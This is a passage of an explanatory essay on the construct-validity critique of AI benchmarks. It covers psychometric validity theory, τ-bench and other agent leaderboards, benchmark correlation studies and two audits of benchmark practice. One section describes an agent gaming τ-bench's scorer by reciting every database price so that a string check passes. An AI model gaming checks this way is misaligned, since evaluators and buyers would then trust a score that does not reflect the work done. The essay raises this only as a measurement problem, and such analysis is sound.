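# The construct-validity critique of AI benchmarks and what it means for agent leaderboards

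## What construct validity is and how an agent benchmark measures

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the ability or property the test is meant to measure. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Since 2021, researchers, most of them at universities, have applied it to AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that a research community uses to compare systems. These researchers argue that people draw stronger conclusions from benchmark scores than the scores can support.

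Many current benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools to work toward a goal over many steps. The surrounding software that runs the model is called the scaffold. An agent leaderboard is a public ranking of agents or models by their score on an agent benchmark. A buyer may assume the top entry is the best agent to use, but whether that is wise depends on what the score measures. In psychology, a *construct* is an ability or property that a test is meant to measure but that cannot be observed directly, such as reasoning or software engineering skill. *Operationalisation* means turning a construct into particular tasks and a scoring rule.

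### Testing a trait without a yardstick

Psychologists once validated a test mainly by correlating its scores with an outside criterion. For example, an employer does not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but a block test is still useful for hiring if its scores predict good work. This method requires a criterion that people trust more than the test.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) considers cases where no such criterion exists. Suppose a researcher suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are "compulsively rigid", and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient never counted dots, but the psychiatrist rated the patient as rigid because the patient, though easy-going on the whole, leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so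 the psychiatrist's rating can't be assumed to be the better measure.

Cronbach and Meehl treated "this test measures anxiety" like any other scientific hypothesis. A theory of anxiety implies relations between anxiety and things people can observe, a web of laws they called the nomological network. In their invented example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test could therefore be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which narrows the possible explanations. Confidence in the hypothesis grows as varied predictions prove correct. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone does not show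 which. In this view, validity is a matter of degree, and a single coefficient can rarely express it.

The same paper states that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* made this idea central to validity theory. For Messick, validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The testing profession's official *Standards*, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), also tie validity to interpretations of scores for proposed uses. The same score can therefore support one interpretation but not another. If an agent completes 27 of 50 scripted booking tasks, reporting that result needs little defence, but concluding from it that the agent can run an airline's service desk needs a great deal.

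Messick also named two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores vary with something other than the construct. For example, difficult wording in a history test lowers the scores of poor readers who know the history, and already knowing a passage by heart raises some readers' comprehension scores.

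### Kinds of evidence

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, to test agents on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail ones. In the airline tasks, a language model plays the customer, and the agent reads the airline's policy, looks up reservations in a mock database and changes them through software tools. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. The construct for the airline tasks might be skill at handling booking requests correctly under an airline's rules.

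The tasks themselves provide some evidence for such a reading. Face validity is whether the test looks like a plausible measure, for example whether an airline's service manager would recognise the requests in the 50 tasks. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, liken this to a sniff test, which a measure needs to pass but which proves little. Content validity is the stricter requirement that the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. Fifty cancellations would look realistic but lack content validity, because the agent must also rebook, charge correctly for baggage and refuse requests that the fare rules exclude.

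Other evidence comes from comparing scores. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct. If experienced supervisors graded the same agents on separate conversations, the agents with high pass rates should get high marks. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of different constructs. If the agents' ranking on bookings almost exactly matched their ranking on a trivia quiz, the booking score might reflect little more than the general strength of the underlying model, in which case the airline would learn nothing from it about bookings in particular. Some overlap is fine, because both tests require a grasp of English. Jacobs and Wallach say that two measures should correlate only as far as their constructs do. They also warn that agreement with an unvalidated test is falsely reassuring.

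Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome that matters. The airline would check whether agents with higher scores went on to make fewer wrong changes in their first months with paying passengers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) also lists ecological validity, which is how closely the test resembles the real setting. For the booking agent, the obvious doubt is whether the simulated customer behaves like a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose language models in the customer's role, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. People gave short replies more often (29% of their turns,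 against 1% for GPT-4o as the customer), while the simulated customers tended to give every detail at once. The participants were recruited online and acted out a script, with no trip of their own at stake, so even the lower figure was not measured under the conditions of a real service desk.

### Reliability, contamination and gaming

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, even if it measures the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill rarely changes that much in a year, which suggests the model was unreliable. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high every morning has the opposite fault, because it is reliable but inaccurate.

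With 50 airline tasks, each task is worth two percentage points. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22% for OpenAI's o4-mini model on its "low" setting and 18% on "high", a difference of two tasks. If the tasks are treated as independent draws, the standard error of a pass rate near 20% is almost six points, so this gap is not evidence that either setting is better. A more reliable measurement would fix this problem, but it would not fix a benchmark whose tasks leave out half the job. The reliability of the measurement is also different from the reliability of the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench to study how consistently agents behave, so consistency is the construct being measured.

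Contamination means that test items appear in a model's training data. The public release of τ-bench includes both the tasks and the correct database changes, so a model could in principle have learned the right rebooking in training. Its score would then partly measure recall. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness, as when some readers already know a test passage by heart. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem in schools, where a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises test scores but not schoolwork. A contaminated score can be highly repeatable, which makes the contamination hard to notice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a benchmark-wide average cannot separate contamination from real improvement, which requires results for individual items.

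An agent games the scorer when it passes without doing the task. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the agent to have seen the answers before. Part of τ-bench's scoring rule checks whether the agent's messages contain certain strings, such as a refund amount. An agent that recited every price in the database would satisfy that check without usefully informing the customer. Its score would reflect skill at finding gaps in the scorer, which may well grow as models improve. A benchmark free of both contamination and gaming can still lack construct validity, because honest success on the wrong tasks is also uninformative.

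### The parts of an agent benchmark

An older language benchmark might consist of questions and an answer key. An agent benchmark has more parts, and its score depends on each of them.

The wording of an agent's instructions can change the same model's score. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor that adds telephone technical support, includes two versions of the support policy, one of which spells out the workflow for each kind of problem. The detailed version slightly raised two models' success in ordinary conversations but lowered it when the researchers had already given them the correct sequence of actions.

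An agent's score also depends on how its tools are designed. In τ-bench, the software enforces some of the rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error message and can try again. But baggage allowances appear only in the policy text, so the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for. If the tool enforced the baggage rule too, the same agent would probably make fewer mistakes and score higher on following rules.

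The simulated environment includes the database and, in this case, the customer. Barres and colleagues had annotators review 100 airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The customer made errors in 47 of them, and in 13 the error prevented the agent from completing the task, which would count against the agent. Using a stronger model would not necessarily fix this, because Zhou and colleagues found that models with greater general capability do not reliably simulate customers more faithfully.

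The scaffold also affects the score. It controls, for example, how much of the conversation the model sees and what happens after a malformed tool call. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists every airline result by scaffold and model, and used one scaffold for all 14 evaluations. That makes the models easier to compare, but some of them might do better with another scaffold, and each score still measures the model and scaffold together.

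The scorer in τ-bench multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1: whether the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may not be sufficient for success. An agent can process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy, and leave the database exactly as it should be. Zhou and colleagues found disagreement in both directions. Their participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the scorer had failed to be successful, and 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. It would be hasty simply to side with the participants, because a customer may be delighted with a change that the airline's rules forbid. The customer's verdict is a criterion like the psychiatrist's rating, and it needs validating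 too. (Later writers on agent benchmarks use *task validity* for the demand that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability, and *outcome validity* for the demand that the scorer records a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.)

What reaches the leaderboard is usually an average over tasks. Two agents can both score 50%, one by handling every cancellation and no rebooking, the other by managing half of each. The average also hides inconsistency, which is why Yao and colleagues proposed a second figure, pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. For a task with *c* passes in *n* trials the estimate is

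C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*; the benchmark then averages this over tasks. An agent that passes six trials out of eight has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^4 of 15/70, about 21%. In 2024 the model GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. An airline that answers the same request thousands of times a day has reason to care about the lower figure.

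A plain pass rate is still the usual measure. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) took nine benchmarks from the reports on three recent frontier models and found enough information to analyse the measures of eight. Five of the eight use a pass rate as their only main measure. The intended construct is stated explicitly for only two.

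### How the idea reached machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach brought this way of thinking into computing through the study of fairness, in a paper posted in 2019 and published at a conference in 2021. They argued that many harms from computational systems arise from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. For instance, some American healthcare models use predicted cost as a proxy for need when selecting patients for extra care. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and they made up only 18% of the patients one model selected. Also in 2021, Raji and colleagues applied the idea to benchmarks said to measure general ability. Audits of existing benchmarks followed, including Stanford's BetterBench in 2024 and the Oxford-led review by Bean and colleagues in 2025.

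Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted a framework from political science with four levels. For the booking agent, the *background concept* is everything that people might mean by good service. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, perhaps "makes every change the policy permits, refuses every change it forbids, and states the cost correctly". The *measurement instruments* are the tasks, the simulated customer and the scoring rule, and the *measurements* are the resulting pass rates. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third, which makes it hard to tell disputes about the definition from disputes about the instruments. The airline and the benchmark's designers might disagree about whether good service includes patience with an upset passenger, and improving the scorer would not resolve that.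 If they agree on the definition but the scorer misreads a refund, an engineer can fix it. Wallach and colleagues also extend the list of evidence with hypothesis validity (whether scores match what people already know about the construct) and consequential validity (what follows from measuring it and using the result).

They answer several objections, including that current evaluations "kind of work" and everybody uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough as people use these systems in more and more real settings. That is reasonable, but they give no case in which a benchmark built their way led to a better decision, and they admit that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough.

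Some of the critics have worked at companies that build AI. The 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues has two authors who worked at Google Research. Wallach works at Microsoft Research, as did 17 of the 2025 framework's 20 authors; the other three were at Michigan and Stanford. The Oxford-led review has an author at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and one of Berndt's co-authors works at the software company SAP. The count of errors by τ-bench's simulated customer came largely from Sierra, which made the benchmark.

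## Whether a finite benchmark can measure a general ability

Every benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, but people often read a high score as evidence of a much broader ability, such as "language understanding". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can support that inference. Their title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues think a "general" benchmark resembles this museum because it contains a limited selection of tasks but has a name that covers far more.

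The critique focuses on two benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers used for a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. GLUE is a suite of English-language tasks from 2018, with a harder successor, SuperGLUE. The designers invited people to read these benchmarks broadly. One of ImageNet's creators called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", and GLUE's full name is General Language Understanding Evaluation.

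### The argument and its premises

The first premise is that designers choose tasks for convenience. Raji and colleagues would expect the tasks in a benchmark of general ability to follow from some theory of that ability. GLUE's designers instead surveyed colleagues informally, got 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. The eight or nine remaining tasks do not explore pragmatics (how context changes what a sentence means) or test negation properly. ImageNet's designers took their categories from WordNet, an English lexical database that other researchers had built for another purpose. The categories range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach".

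The second premise is that every dataset has a limited scope and reflects somebody's point of view. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, against 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, or even of spices. ImageNet's objects also tend to sit in the middle of the frame. Shirali and Hardt, who otherwise defend benchmarks, support this premise in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. They found that models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on a similar collection assembled from captions alone. They trace the difference to the fact that ImageNet's makers looked at the images when filtering them, which favours stereotypical examples.

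The third premise is that competition turns the benchmark into the field's goal. Raji and colleagues point to chess in the 1960s, which drew AI researchers towards the search methods that won games and away from other problems. Companies also use benchmark results in marketing. In January 2021 Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI". Baidu had earlier cheated on ImageNet to support its product claims.

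Raji and colleagues conclude from this that a high score does not show general ability, and that no larger or better dataset could show it. The premises support the first conclusion much better than the second. Psychological tests are also finite and written by people with a point of view, yet Cronbach and Meehl thought such a test could support claims about a trait if its scores fitted a wide enough web of predictions. The designers of ImageNet and GLUE had not supplied that kind of evidence. Whether anyone could depends on whether systems that do well on the chosen tasks also do well on the ones left out, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* is a position paper with no new measurements of that.

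Raji and colleagues do not want to abolish benchmarks. They accept those that test a concrete, well-scoped task in a known setting, as the early shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation did in the 1980s. For broader questions they recommend other methods:

- test suites whose authors vary the items systematically, to find which parts of a problem remain hard;
- audits and analyses of errors, including separate results for different groups of people;
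- ablation, which means removing a component of a system to see what it contributed;
- measurements of properties other than output, such as energy and memory use.

None of these yields a single number for ranking systems. This is partly intentional, but it makes more work for a buyer choosing between two systems.

### Coding benchmarks in 2026

Agent benchmarks look closer to the well-scoped kind, since fixing a bug is a real job and labelling dog breeds is not. However, in Berndt and colleagues' survey of coding benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual had a stated construct. For six others, one of the researchers inferred the construct from how the designers described their tasks. For example, the researcher labelled SWE-bench Pro's construct "software development capability" because its designers wrote about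 capturing the complexity of real-world software development.

Three of the benchmarks were labelled "software engineering capability", but they test rather different things. In DeepSWE, the agent makes large changes to existing projects from fairly short descriptions. In SWE-bench Multilingual, it resolves reported issues in nine programming languages. In SWE-Atlas, it answers questions about a codebase, writes tests and refactors code (restructures it without changing what it does). A company that wants an agent for one of these jobs learns little from the shared label. Berndt and colleagues add that good results on writing code do not necessarily show that an agent can work out requirements, design a system's architecture, review code or maintain existing systems.

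Raji and colleagues' complaint about convenience applies to some of these benchmarks more than others. SWE-bench Multilingual uses GitHub issues that developers had already resolved, presumably in part because they were readily available. People wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch. The maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote FrontierCode's tasks and set its criteria, and the aim is code that a human reviewer would accept into the project. That target is narrow enough for someone to check, which is roughly what Raji and colleagues asked for.

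Benchmark designers could report more about their tasks. Of the seven benchmarks whose task data Berndt and colleagues could examine, two give the difficulty of each task and four give its programming language. Without such details, readers can't easily tell whether a score reflects broad skill or success on one easy type of task. But Berndt and colleagues caution that they have not shown any benchmark to be invalid. They recorded what the designers reported and did not audit how anyone had validated the tests, so there may be evidence they did not record. Their findings are mainly about missing definitions. Finding out what scores measure requires comparing many models on many benchmarks.

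### Testing the labels against the scores

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Wallach and Jacobs are among the co-authors, so the measurement critics were testing their own idea. The team labeled each benchmark by what its designers said it measured. Seventeen fell under four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and 39 under seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests.

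The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models produced the expected answer format. In bAbI, for example, the instructions demanded a one-word answer, but for 52 of the 1,000 questions the scorer accepted only a two-word route such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

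Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of rankings, which is 1 if the two are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the labels mean something, rankings should agree under the same label (convergent validity) and agree less under different ones (discriminant validity). The capability benchmarks passed the first test but mostly failed the second. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, and only summarization produced distinct rankings. The safety benchmarks often failed the first test, with correlations within refusal, bias and safety detection that were close to zero or negative.

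The team also checked individual answers. In the simplest item response model, the chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this once with a single ability θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark, then predicted answers they had held back. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 on average for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so the gain was no larger when the benchmarks had different labels. For refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), the gain was 0.062. The method can therefore detect a difference, but this case is easier than separating two related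 skills because models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal.

BBQ, a test of social bias, is Desai and colleagues' clearest case of a doubtful label. For example, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model may choose John because it stereotypes men or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ may still catch biased models, but a model's accuracy could rise because it reads more carefully, without it becoming less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

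Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how researchers score them. When the team predicted the correlation between two benchmarks, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by another language model) had twice the weight of a shared concept, 0.275 against 0.138. The effect of a shared concept disappeared when the team grouped the formats into only two categories, grading by a language model and everything else. Coding benchmarks that use the pass rate on automated tests might agree partly for the same reason.

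These results may not hold for agents, though. To save computing power, Desai and colleagues excluded every task that took more than one turn, so they tested no agents. They also did not control for overall model strength, which alone could make reasoning and knowledge look alike.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *benchmark correlations* a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Such high correlations may mean that the labels do not separate distinct abilities, so a company that reports high scores for both reasoning and knowledge has reported roughly the same thing twice. They may instead mean that a common factor exists, and that a broad index can measure it even if single benchmarks can't. Epoch AI takes something like the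 second view.

Epoch AI relies on this agreement to combine 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical model, which places the capability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale, much as in the formula above. Because the benchmarks have some AI models in common, the index can compare models that never took the same test. An AI model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks, and the statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is.

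If the common factor is real, it weakens Raji's first premise. An arbitrary collection of tasks would still put models in roughly the right order, because models that do better on the chosen tasks would mostly do better on others too. But a high correlation is weaker evidence for a common factor than it looks. Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks include models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age.

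Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for why the factor exists. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same under either explanation, but only the deep one gives a reason to expect good performance on a task that no developer has worked on.

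The same analysis used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component accounted for about half, with positive weights on the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a desktop computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, hence the title. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. The result is awkward for anyone choosing an agent, because the single number seems to lose the most information about agent tasks. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index score and still be very capable in its domain, and it now also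 publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate ability from model size. This was a master's thesis at Oxford by one of the lead authors of the review of 445 benchmarks. In what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores:

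capability = *w* log *n* + a part that size does not explain

score = a weighted sum of capabilities + measurement error

Here *n* is the model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and *w* is how strongly size affects that capability. The scores are for 19 kinds of short puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Their average rank correlation was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what size alone would predict, so size explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains.

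An ordinary factor model of the same data produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while the structured model produced two large ones, with 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for the AI models' size and that the structured model removed it. The thesis's comparisons make this doubtful. The structured model also adjusts for the S-shaped relation between capability and score, and a version with that adjustment but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The adjustment therefore seems to explain most of the change. The structured model also predicted scores on left-out puzzles somewhat better than a rival method, but the improvement was not statistically significant. And if larger AI models are better at most things, size is a cause of general ability, so a correlation with size does not show that the factor is spurious.

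### Rankings that survive a change of dataset

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on different grounds. In an essay for the institute, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he grants most of the criticism but argues that benchmarks reliably rank models. Accuracy often changes sharply from one dataset to another, but the order of the models tends to hold. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provided early evidence from new test images collected to match the originals. On one version of the new test, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that the order also stays much the same under different scoring rules, even though about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels.

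Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further and built a dataset of the same size as ImageNet but as unlike it as possible. They chose 1,000 deliberately arbitrary categories, none of them from ImageNet, and selected web images by their captions with no human labelling. They then trained nine well-known image classifier designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets.

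This answers Raji's first premise well when the purpose is to compare methods. The categories were even more arbitrary than ImageNet's, but this made no difference to the ranking. It also answers part of the third premise, because years of competition on ImageNet had evidently not selected designs that worked only there. It does not answer the second premise, since the accuracy figures still depended heavily on the dataset. It also does not show that a high score means general ability, and Salaudeen and Hardt say explicitly that their result should not be extended to using scores to measure what a model can do.

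Benchmarks are limited even as a way to compare methods. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested ImageNet designs on six practical datasets, including wildlife photographs from camera traps. On four of them, designs later than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no progress. A gain of ten points on ImageNet went with a gain of less than half a point on the practical task (a slope below 0.05). When differences are that small, even a correct ranking can be of little use.

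Hardt concedes that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that average many tasks for language models. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order at the top. Developers also train on different and often secret data, so a worse model may score higher because it has had more practice at the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to correct for this across 61 models and 24 benchmarks by giving every model the same training on each benchmark's practice data before testing it.

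With the models as released, agreement between two benchmarks averaged 0.52 on Kendall's τ, which means they ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. After equal training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and a single factor explained 86% of the variance in scores. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore probably came from unequal preparation. This is some of the best evidence for a common factor, but the models were fairly small (up to 14 billion parameters), and the factor is what Zhang and colleagues call potential, meaning how well a model does after further training. Measuring potential is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model. A company that uses the model as delivered also relies on the developer's preparation, and Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful in that case.

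Tuning models equally before a test might also reduce the harm from competition. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that current benchmarks give developers a game with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. With equal tuning, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality. If so, the trouble Raji and colleagues blame on competition comes partly from the rules of the test, which organisers could change. Agent benchmarks would be a hard place to start because they can be small. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, while Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work in Berndt's survey, has 66 tasks.

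## What two audits of benchmarks found

Desai and colleagues checked benchmark labels against the scores of many models. Two earlier audits, by a Stanford team in 2024 and an Oxford-led team in 2025, examined how designers build benchmarks and what they report about them. Both teams took their definition of a benchmark from Raji and colleagues.

### Stanford's BetterBench

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, drawn from interviews with more than 20 people who build, use, study or regulate AI and from advice on benchmarking in other fields, such as bioinformatics and transistor hardware. Fourteen criteria concern design, such as whether the designers define the concept they are testing and explain how to interpret a score. Eleven concern implementation, such as whether the evaluation code is available. Three concern maintenance, such as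 whether users have someone to contact, and the rest concern documentation.

A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its designers mentioned the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark and then agreed on a final score. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good. Sixteen of the benchmarks test foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and eight test other systems, such as programs that play Atari games.

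The average score was 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results, and four more had scripts for only some of the results. For 14 of the 24, the designers neither ran the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the gap between two models is larger than the gap between two runs of the same model.

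MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, received a usability score of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, received 11.0. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers reported results on both for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 without mentioning the difference in quality, which could mislead readers. But usability scores average the criteria for implementation, documentation and maintenance, so MMLU's lower score means that it is harder to rerun and less well documented than GPQA, and does not establish that its questions are a worse test of knowledge.

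Reuel and colleagues did not assess construct validity, because doing so would presumably take in-depth analysis by experts in each benchmark's field. A high score, even on design, therefore does not show that a benchmark is valid. In the conference version of the paper, they ranked BBQ, a test of social bias, ninth of the 24 benchmarks on design. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ accuracy correlates more with reasoning scores than with other measures of bias. AgentBench, which tests language models as agents, ranked fifth on design, second on documentation, about fifth on maintenance and tenth on implementation. A company can conclude from these ranks that AgentBench's designers described it comparatively well, but not that the top-ranked agent would be good at any particular job.

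Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a minimum BetterBench score before accepting a benchmark as proof of compliance. Such a rule would exclude some benchmarks that nobody can rerun. But every criterion counts equally, and the researchers admit that designers could raise their scores by meeting the easy ones, such as adding comments to their code, so a benchmark could pass and still measure the wrong thing. The safer, more modest proposal in the team's policy brief, *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), is that official guidance should state plainly that benchmarks vary in quality. The reasons behind each score are in the online BetterBench database.

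### The Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues covered many more benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The team sorted 50 papers by hand to check the automated screening and found that the model had discarded one of the nine relevant ones.

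Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon (the review's word for the construct) they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested and 52.2% widely agreed, so about 41% of all papers (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely agreed definition. The other 59% are not all at fault, because a term like "reasoning" has several legitimate meanings, and Bean and colleagues recommend that designers choose one and state it.

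Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a plain-language request. More than a quarter (28.5%) used only constructed tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of people in a fictional conversation. Designers relied only on convenience sampling, which means taking items that are easy to get, in 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly on it in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

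Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers were lenient about what counted, accepting, for example, a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Just 23 papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. A medical benchmark could do this by comparing a model's exam score with how well the model helps doctors in practice.

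These percentages are less precise than they look. Two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

(observed agreement − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *k* is the number of possible answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate, but several of the headline questions did much worse. Reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon. With two possible answers, that gives a kappa of 0.07, barely better than tossing coins. It was 0.12 for the sampling method, 0.15 for the realism of the tasks and 0.31 for whether the paper offered validity evidence. The 78.2% figure, and the 41% derived from it, are therefore rough estimates at best.

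Agreement was much higher (0.85) on whether a paper's claims stayed within its own definition. Reviewers judged that they did in 435 papers and did not in 18. This is some evidence against the view that benchmark designers routinely oversell their results, although a very broad definition permits very broad claims, so some overselling could still pass this check. Much of the overinterpretation may happen later, when companies and journalists quote the scores, which the review did not examine.

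### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They address four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Recommendations | Examples from the checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what the score is supposed to mean | Define the phenomenon; justify construct validity | State which aspects the benchmark leaves out; explain the choice of tasks |
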